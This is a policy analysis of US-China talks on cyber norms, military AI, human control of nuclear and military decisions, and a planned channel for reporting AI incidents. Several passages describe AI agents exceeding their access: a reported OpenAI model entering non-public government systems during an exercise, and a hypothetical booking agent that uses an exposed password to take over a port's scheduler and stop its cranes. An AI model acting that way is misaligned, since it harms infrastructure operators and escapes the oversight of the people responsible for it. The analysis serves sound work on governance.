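American officials mostly use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data. At the UN, China and Russia have long preferred the term "information security", which also covers what people read. In 2011 they and two Central Asian governments proposed a code of conduct under which states would cooperate to curb information that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Washington saw this as an excuse for censorship. Chinese officials also use the word "cybersecurity", but China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law covers content too, forbidding people to use networks to incite subversion.

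If the two governments agreed during a standoff to stop all cyberattacks for 48 hours, American hackers might stop while another agency kept posting stories about corrupt Chinese generals on Chinese social media. (Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a covert campaign of this kind.) Washington would believe it was keeping the truce, but Beijing might believe the Americans had used it as cover for an attack on the Communist Party. American officials also worry about foreign propaganda but usually treat it as a separate problem from hacking. An agreement that listed the acts to be stopped, such as entering networks, deleting data and running fake accounts, would avoid a dispute over what counts as a cyberattack.

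### The UN norms of 2015

Despite these differences, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in July 2015 on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Obama and Xi welcomed the norms that September, when they made their promise about commercial theft, and the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms.

Several of the norms deal with critical infrastructure, such as power, water and telephone systems. A state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its obligations under international law and intentionally damages these systems or stops them from serving the public. It should protect its own infrastructure, respond when another state asks for help with an attack, and respond to requests to curb attacks coming from its territory.

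Existing norms don't clearly cover intrusions like Volt Typhoon. There is no public evidence that the hackers cut off anyone's water or electricity, so a Chinese lawyer could argue that the intrusions broke no norm, whoever was behind them. An American lawyer could answer that preparing to break a rule is irresponsible, although Obama's 2012 directive told American agencies to prepare in much the same way. An explicit ban on pre-positioning would also bind the United States, which may be why it has preferred to condemn particular Chinese campaigns.

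The reference to international law causes further trouble because the two governments read that law differently. In 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer, Paul Ney, said he did not see enough state practice to conclude that customary law generally forbids entering networks in another country without its consent. China's official position puts sovereignty first and treats much more foreign intrusion as unlawful. The two governments also disagree about how the law applies in war, when a port or power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target. A second group of UN experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, largely because they could not settle how self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. The United States would therefore most need the infrastructure norm in a war over Taiwan, where the norm is weakest.

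Nobody has the authority to decide whether a state has broken a norm. The 2015 report says that governments should substantiate accusations against other states, and Beijing can cite this whenever Washington keeps the intelligence behind an accusation secret. American officials can reply by citing the norm on infrastructure. All UN members have since reaffirmed the norms, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum to discuss them, but it has no power to judge disputes.

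The norms work better where they are specific. Under one of them, states should not harm each other's official computer emergency teams or use their own teams for attacks. These teams are known organisations with published addresses, so a government can tell its hackers to leave them alone. A list of forbidden targets, starting with nuclear command systems and hospitals, would likewise be easier to follow than a general rule about damage, though a state might have to reveal where its sensitive networks are to get them listed.

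### Declarations on military AI

Governments have drafted separate texts for military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023, and the United States presented its own declaration at the first one. All the texts in this table are non-binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
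| US Political Declaration, February 2023, revised that November | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, Geneva, November 2026 | Accepted it after opposing binding rules | Accepted it |

Both countries signed the Hague document, the least demanding of the texts, which mostly called for responsible use and more discussion. The more practical US Political Declaration calls on governments to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, train users not to trust the systems too much, and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. The February version also called for human control over decisions about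 nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

The Seoul blueprint restored the nuclear language, and China didn't endorse it, although it isn't clear that the language was the reason. By the 2026 summit in Spain, the United States had a new administration that disliked such texts, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while rivals moved ahead.

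Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva produced an agreement on 21 November 2026 to write an instrument that "may not carry any legal obligations", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The parties gave themselves two years to write it. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the underlying convention could have blocked the outcome.

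China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that it could do so without giving up much. Under its definition, a weapon must be lethal, need no human at any stage, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met every condition. A drone that hunts down sailors by itself would fall outside the definition if somebody could call it back. The American position sounds less restrictive. The United States says existing law is enough, and its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders considerable discretion.

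### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi had one clear success, at their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two accounts matched closely, which is unusual for these meetings.

The 2024 Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France went further, committing to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The Lima statement doesn't cover the information behind a decision, so a president could comply with it while ordering a launch because an AI warning system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. It also doesn't specify who must decide, so a government could leave the decision to a junior officer.

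A Soviet system called Perimeter, which became operational in the 1980s, shows how limited human control over a nuclear launch can be. The leadership could switch it on if they feared a surprise attack. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a bunker. Perimeter arguably fits the Lima wording because people would still make the decision, but those officers would know little beyond the sensor data.

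### What Bessent said in November 2026

The understanding about other military operations is much less firm. It rests on a television interview Bessent gave on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a supply drone choosing its route, while the last covers only the start of an operation, so software could pick every target after that.

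Neither the Chinese nor the English version of Beijing's account mentions any of this. Both attribute the call to keep AI under human control to Xi alone, and the Chinese version separately lists what the two sides agreed on, chiefly an action plan for the relationship. Bessent may have revealed a private exchange that Beijing chose to leave out, or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

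The word "major" implies a threshold but doesn't define it. Sinking a destroyer would surely count, but a drone firing on one militia boat might not, nor might code that slows a port's cranes for an afternoon. A blockade could consist of a thousand such acts, each minor to the government that carries it out, but the other side would judge them by their combined effect.

"Involved" could describe an officer who chooses each target, approves a list of targets, watches and can stop the system, or wrote its settings a month ago. Even the stricter kinds of involvement can mean little when decisions have to be made quickly. An officer who has to approve 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift has about 43 seconds for each, with no breaks.

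A pledge this loose could also make an accident more dangerous. If Beijing believed that an American always takes part in major attacks, and a software fault then caused an autonomous US boat to kill Chinese sailors, Beijing would have more reason to think that someone had ordered the attack. Washington would have to admit either that it had broken the pledge or that the pledge had never covered such boats.

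### Why neither pledge can be verified

Inspectors can't see human control the way New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. A software setting determines whether the same drone waits for permission or fires by itself, and its owner can change that setting after the inspectors leave. Checking the nuclear pledge would mean letting a rival study the command system, which no nuclear power is likely to allow because the rival might find a way to disable it. Even full access would show only how the system worked that day, and a signature in a log doesn't prove that the officer read anything before signing.

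The best argument for the 2024 statement is that a rule nobody can check may still hold if neither side gains by breaking it. Leaders have little wish to let a machine make a decision as important as launching nuclear weapons, and Xi has spent years concentrating military authority in himself. A government could be more tempted to delegate that decision if it feared that an attack would kill its leaders or cut their communications. Some teams in the *Hacking Nuclear Stability* wargames had this fear and delegated launch authority to machines. The argument is weaker for the 2026 understanding, because a navy that lets its drones fire without waiting might win a battle it would otherwise lose.

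Partial checks may be possible after an incident. Each navy could record what its autonomous boats did and send the other side a daily digital fingerprint of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If a boat later fired by mistake, its owner could hand over the record, and the other government could confirm that nobody had changed it since the incident. But that government couldn't confirm that the record was accurate to begin with, and the owner might refuse to share the file because it might reveal how the boat finds its targets.

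Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that governments could regulate the observable behavior of AI systems, which can be checked without inspecting their software. The 2014 rules for ships already work this way. The US and Chinese navies could agree that uncrewed boats will carry a distinctive light, answer radio calls within a minute and stay a fixed distance from crewed ships. A captain could check compliance by watching the boats and timing their replies.

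## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a warning channel for cases in which an AI agent gets out of a company's computers and into a foreign network. Rules about visible behaviour, which suit boats that a captain can watch, do little about this problem. Each government described the channel in one sentence of its account of the agreement.

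### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump's team took office with little interest in continuing Biden's AI talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that this changed within weeks in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. Some Chinese experts already wanted one, including Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. In August 2025 he had proposed a hotline for senior AI officials to warn each other when a model behaved unexpectedly.

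The United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit to hold talks on AI. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Bessent had promised a protocol to keep criminals and other private groups from exploiting the strongest models. Bessent also said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. By July, Reuters had learned that he would lead the American side at talks in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the two sides to agree at most on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. There is no public sign that they agreed even on those terms.

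On 20 September Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bessent's proposal that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Chinese officials confirmed that they had discussed AI but didn't mention the proposal. Five days after the meeting, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel.

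It isn't clear how much the two governments had agreed. On 3 October, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. Bessent may have given the interview before the summit, or the governments may have agreed to have a channel without agreeing on what to send through it.

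Bessent gave the fullest public description in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

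When the presidents met there on 19 November, Xi asked for closer communication about AI's security risks, and Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Bessent promoted a different agreement on television the next day, the loosely worded pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions.

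### The two September texts

The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time. The table compares its wording, as quoted by The Korea Times, with the Chinese list that Xinhua published the next day.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
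| Its status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

Whether the governments described the arrangements as existing or planned matters more than the names they used. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, but both governments said only that they had agreed to create the channel, and neither claimed in September that the channel was working. The American wording was "by" November and the Chinese wording was "in" November, a small difference, though a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

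AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Trade consultations are listed separately, as the fifth item. Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had said the first AI dialogue took place under those consultations, so it is unclear whether later rounds are also part of them.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Whether the exchange took place depends on what the governments count as one. The Korea Times took the November date to refer to the Shenzhen summit itself. Both presidents brought up AI, so the exchange took place if a conversation between them is enough. Bessent, however, had described delegations comparing how they test models, and there was no public report of such an exchange by early December.

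Likewise, neither government had announced by then that anyone could send a message through the channel. They might have set it up without saying so, since governments often keep the details of such lines private. But AsiaOne's account of Bessent's 20 November interview, in which he listed the trip's successes, doesn't mention the channel, so it probably wasn't working yet.

### Why the Treasury leads

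A finance ministry is an unusual choice to lead talks about out-of-control AI, and neither government has explained it. The most likely reason is that this was the channel that worked. Bessent and He had ended the rare-earth crisis of October 2025 and had kept meeting since. Meanwhile, the bodies that led the American side in Geneva had been weakened. Trump cut the staff of the National Security Council sharply in 2025, and the State Department's post for emerging technology disappeared in the change of government. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to how it was staffed.

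One advantage of the arrangement is that He Lifeng sits on the Communist Party's Politburo and can take a question to Xi. Another is that the two teams already meet several times a year about tariffs, so the AI talks don't need a separate summit. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) also lists new boards for trade and investment, which give the same officials more reasons to stay in contact.

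The named participants in September were trade and finance officials. None were soldiers, intelligence officers or AI specialists, although specialists may have attended the working-level meetings. If an AI agent got into a military network, Bessent and He would both have to consult colleagues who had never taken part in the talks. Greer said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded.

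Another drawback of reporting accidents to the Treasury is that it also imposes sanctions on foreign hackers, as it did on the Sichuan company linked to Salt Typhoon. A Chinese firm that had just lost control of an AI agent would be reporting the accident to the department that could block its access to dollars.

Beijing may also see the dialogue mainly as part of the wider relationship. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares Beijing's approach to the 2024 talks with earlier climate dialogues, which were technical but also served to steady relations. That precedent is not encouraging, because China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi went to Taiwan, on the same day it cancelled military talks.

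### What a working channel has to specify

Almost everything public about the channel comes from Bessent. China has confirmed only that it agreed to establish one.

| Question | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | The American proposal covered national security events. Bessent later said "serious incidents". No threshold or examples | Reported, in outline only |
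| Who reports? | Either government, about its own models. No office named | Public, in outline only |
| How fast? | Swiftly, with no deadline | Public, in outline only |
| What does a report disclose? | Nothing | Unknown |
| How does the receiver know it is genuine? | Nothing | Unknown |
| Who has to reply? | Nothing | Unknown |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Unknown |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the first and fourth gaps on the day the agreement became public, and both were still open two months later. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, worries most about the first and last gaps. He argues that unless the two sides agree on criteria for giving notice and on how to respond, one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

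Under the International Health Regulations, a government must assess a disease outbreak against four questions: whether its effects on health are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must report the outbreak within 24 hours. A similar test for AI incidents might cover whether the harm is serious, whether the operator has lost control, whether the agent has reached the other country's networks, and whether the other side could mistake the incident for an attack.

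Such a test would require governments to report some incidents that harmed nobody. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Had the service been Chinese, the third answer would be yes and the fourth probably yes, so Washington would have to report the intrusion. Reporting it might be right, because Chinese investigators could have found it first. But if agents break into systems like this every week, the officials who read the reports will soon stop paying attention.

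The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is a useful precedent for deciding who should report AI incidents. Governments wrote it after the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for almost three days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. The convention, which the United States and China both joined, requires a government to report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction as well as its own. The same rule for AI would stop either government from claiming that it had no responsibility for a company's agent.

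A deadline only helps if the government knows what has happened. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident and most other companies four hours. The rules seem to be meant for victims, and a company whose agent causes trouble abroad may not think they apply to it. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report one false tip to the police.

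A first report could be short, stating only when the incident started, which network addresses it came from, how to stop it, and whom to call. A company would not have to hand over its model to provide this. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reported, though he thinks distrust could hinder even this.

Authenticating messages is easier than it looks. Someone could fake a phone call from a Chinese official with a cloned voice, so a written message is safer, provided it carries a code that no third party can copy. The original hotline to Moscow used random keys on paper tape. Each key was used once, and the two governments delivered the tapes through their embassies. Used properly, such keys are secure whatever mathematicians or AI models discover, which is useful after the encryption findings of December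 2026.

The reply may matter more than the code, because Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered. The governments could require the receiving office to acknowledge every message within minutes, even if it had nothing to add. An acknowledgement commits nobody to a position, so a junior duty officer could send one without Xi's approval.

Whether either government sends a second alert will depend on how the other responds to the first. In November 2021 South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within about two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. If a Chinese laboratory reported an escaped AI agent and Washington cited the report in its next chip rule, Beijing would learn not to report such incidents. The governments could promise not to use an alert as grounds for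 sanctions or trade restrictions, at least when the sender reports quickly and helps to stop the damage. Either could break that promise, but it would then receive no more alerts from the other.

### A port stops working

A hypothetical case shows how the hours would be spent. A software company in Hangzhou runs an AI agent that books unloading slots for its customers' containers. One evening the agent finds no free slots at a large terminal in southern California. It uses a password that a contractor had left exposed to enter the terminal's scheduling system and moves its customers to the front of the queue. The changes conflict with each other and cause the cranes to stop.

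The hypothetical failure happens during a tense week over Taiwan, while US Navy supplies are waiting at the port. Chinese companies built the port's cranes, as they did nearly 80% of the ship-loading cranes at American ports. The failure starts at midnight in Washington, which is 9 pm at the port and 1 pm in Beijing. In the right-hand column, each government has a duty officer and can send questions as well as warnings. The real governments have not promised either of these arrangements.

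| Hour | Without the channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Terminal staff look for a faulty update | The same |
| 3 | They find an unknown user changing the schedule and tell the Coast Guard | The same |
| 5 | Investigators trace the commands to a server that a Chinese company rents. Officials think of Volt Typhoon | The same, but Washington also sends Beijing the times and the server's address. Beijing acknowledges at once |
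| 8 | The White House asks the Chinese embassy, which asks the foreign ministry, where it is 9 pm | Chinese police identify the company and phone its engineers |
| 10 | Other ports disconnect their systems. The Navy orders two ships to sail early | The company stops the agent. Beijing reports the exact minute, which matches the port's records |
| 20 | The company's staff arrive at work, read customers' complaints and stop the agent | Engineers from both countries compare records |
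| 30 | The embassy delivers an explanation. Chinese officers have spent most of a day watching American ships leave in a hurry | The governments argue about who pays |

With the channel, the agent is stopped ten hours sooner and the ships have one less reason to leave. Almost all of that benefit comes from Washington asking a question at hour five. The company doesn't know about the problem until someone phones it, so until then Beijing has nothing to warn Washington about. A warning-only channel, which is all Bessent has described, would have made no difference for the first 20 hours. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear accidents let either side inform the other about an unexplained incident or ask about one.

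The second version could also go wrong. A duty officer at the commerce ministry might be unable to get the police to act that evening. The Ministry of State Security might tell him to say nothing until it had checked whether the agent was one of its own. American investigators might refuse to send the server's address because doing so would show how they had traced the commands.

If an American AI agent stopped a Chinese port instead, Washington would have to find the right company in the middle of the night, and it has the beginnings of a way to do so. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group that brings AI developers together with hospitals, banks and energy companies to share the software flaws that AI models find. The group would need to cover runaway agents as well.

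### How far to believe a message

A government that had attacked the port on purpose could also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. Some invented numbers show how much this matters.

Suppose American officials at hour five think there is a 60% chance that the attack is deliberate. Suppose also that an innocent government would send an explanation within a day 90% of the time, and a guilty one would send a false explanation half the time. If an explanation arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to 45%, which would not reassure a president much. If the explanation comes with proof that the agent has stopped, and a guilty government would provide both only 10% of the time because it would be giving up its own attack, the chance falls to 14%. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from stopping the agent and proving it.

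Having a channel also creates a risk. On the same numbers, if no explanation arrives within a day, the chance of a deliberate attack rises from 60% to 88%. Officials who might have blamed slow diplomacy for the silence before the channel existed could now take it as a sign of guilt, even though the other government may still be looking for the company. It would help if that government replied early to say it was investigating, and if both sides understood that an answer often takes more than a day.

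Beijing could also report an invented accident to see how Washington reacts, or to learn which ports check their systems first. But a government that did this often would ruin a channel it might need itself.

### What each side would learn

Bessent presents the channel partly as a way to learn more about Chinese AI. He wants to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026). A year of honest reports would show each government how often the other country's laboratories lose control of their agents, which no benchmark measures. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start, according to ThePrint.

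Reports also reveal weaknesses. In the port case, Beijing learns that a terminal used by the US Navy leaves passwords exposed, and Washington learns what a Chinese commercial agent can do without help. The terminal's operator can change the passwords in an hour, so revealing that weakness does little harm. Reporting a new kind of flaw in equipment that takes years to replace would be far more dangerous. In such a case, a government could report the effects and withhold the method until it had made repairs. The channel would then be less useful as a source of information but would keep most of its value in a crisis.

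Private companies would hold most of the evidence, and the American government has limited power to demand it. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of new models were voluntary, though it reserved the right to intervene. According to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build systems for early warning and emergency response in AI. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well China's systems work.

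Trump's dislike of new rules could become a problem here. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported, and in Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump can accept a message channel without contradicting himself because it doesn't limit anyone's models. But Washington may have nothing to send through it unless American companies are required to report their accidents to the government within hours, which would be a new rule.

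### Bargaining over chips

American critics of such talks fear that Beijing will use them to win relief from the chip controls, as it tried to do in Geneva. China does care about the controls. Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai recalled that, before the May summit, people looked for signals in whether Nvidia's Jensen Huang would join Trump's delegation. He boarded the presidential plane at the last minute, during a refuelling stop in Alaska.

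So far the fear has not come true. Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the channel in September although Greer had kept chips out of the talks, and Washington tightened the controls in November. But the new chip rule may have hurt the dialogue. Washington issued it three days before the summit that was supposed to advance the dialogue, and no one has reported a separate exchange since. The rule may not be the reason, since the officials involved were also busy with an unfinished tariff deal. After the summit, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed both the chip rule and the tariff deal as possible strains on relations.

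Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the link to chip controls among the issues the two sides still have to settle. Keeping chips out of the dialogue makes it easier to have a narrow conversation about accidents, but it may also give Beijing less reason to attend. The dialogue would probably lapse before the incident channel. It depends on enthusiasm from both sides, while a working channel needs little, because each country would want the other's warnings even when relations are bad. The governments would be wise to write the channel's rules so that it can run without the dialogue.

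Washington, too, is tempted to bargain. Bessent's view that Beijing wants guardrails because it is behind implies that the United States can grant or withhold safety talks. A Chinese official who heard that might conclude that the United States was raising worries about accidents to slow Chinese companies down.

### Models that anyone can download

Bessent says Chinese open-weight models are a large part of his worry. He described them to Axios as 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, "without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world". He also said that Kimi, the Moonshot model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped to convince Beijing of the danger. Chinese officials haven't confirmed this account of their thinking. Brown points to another Chinese fear, that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information, though few American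 officials would regard that as an incident.

Chinese experts have defended open models on safety grounds. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying argued that people can find and fix problems more easily when they can see how a model works. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist, answered that criminals can exploit the same openness. Both are right, so the channel would have to deal with models that are easier to fix but also easier for criminals to misuse.

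Bessent speaks of each government reporting incidents involving its own country's models. If a gang in Brazil downloaded a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and shut down the port in California, it would be unclear which government should report the attack. The model's maker, Moonshot, would have no record of it, and Beijing would know less about it than the port did. Beijing could still help, because Moonshot would know how the model typically behaves and might recognise that behaviour in the port's logs. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that other countries may follow the American and Chinese precedent. In this case Brazil would have to, because only its police could stop the attack.
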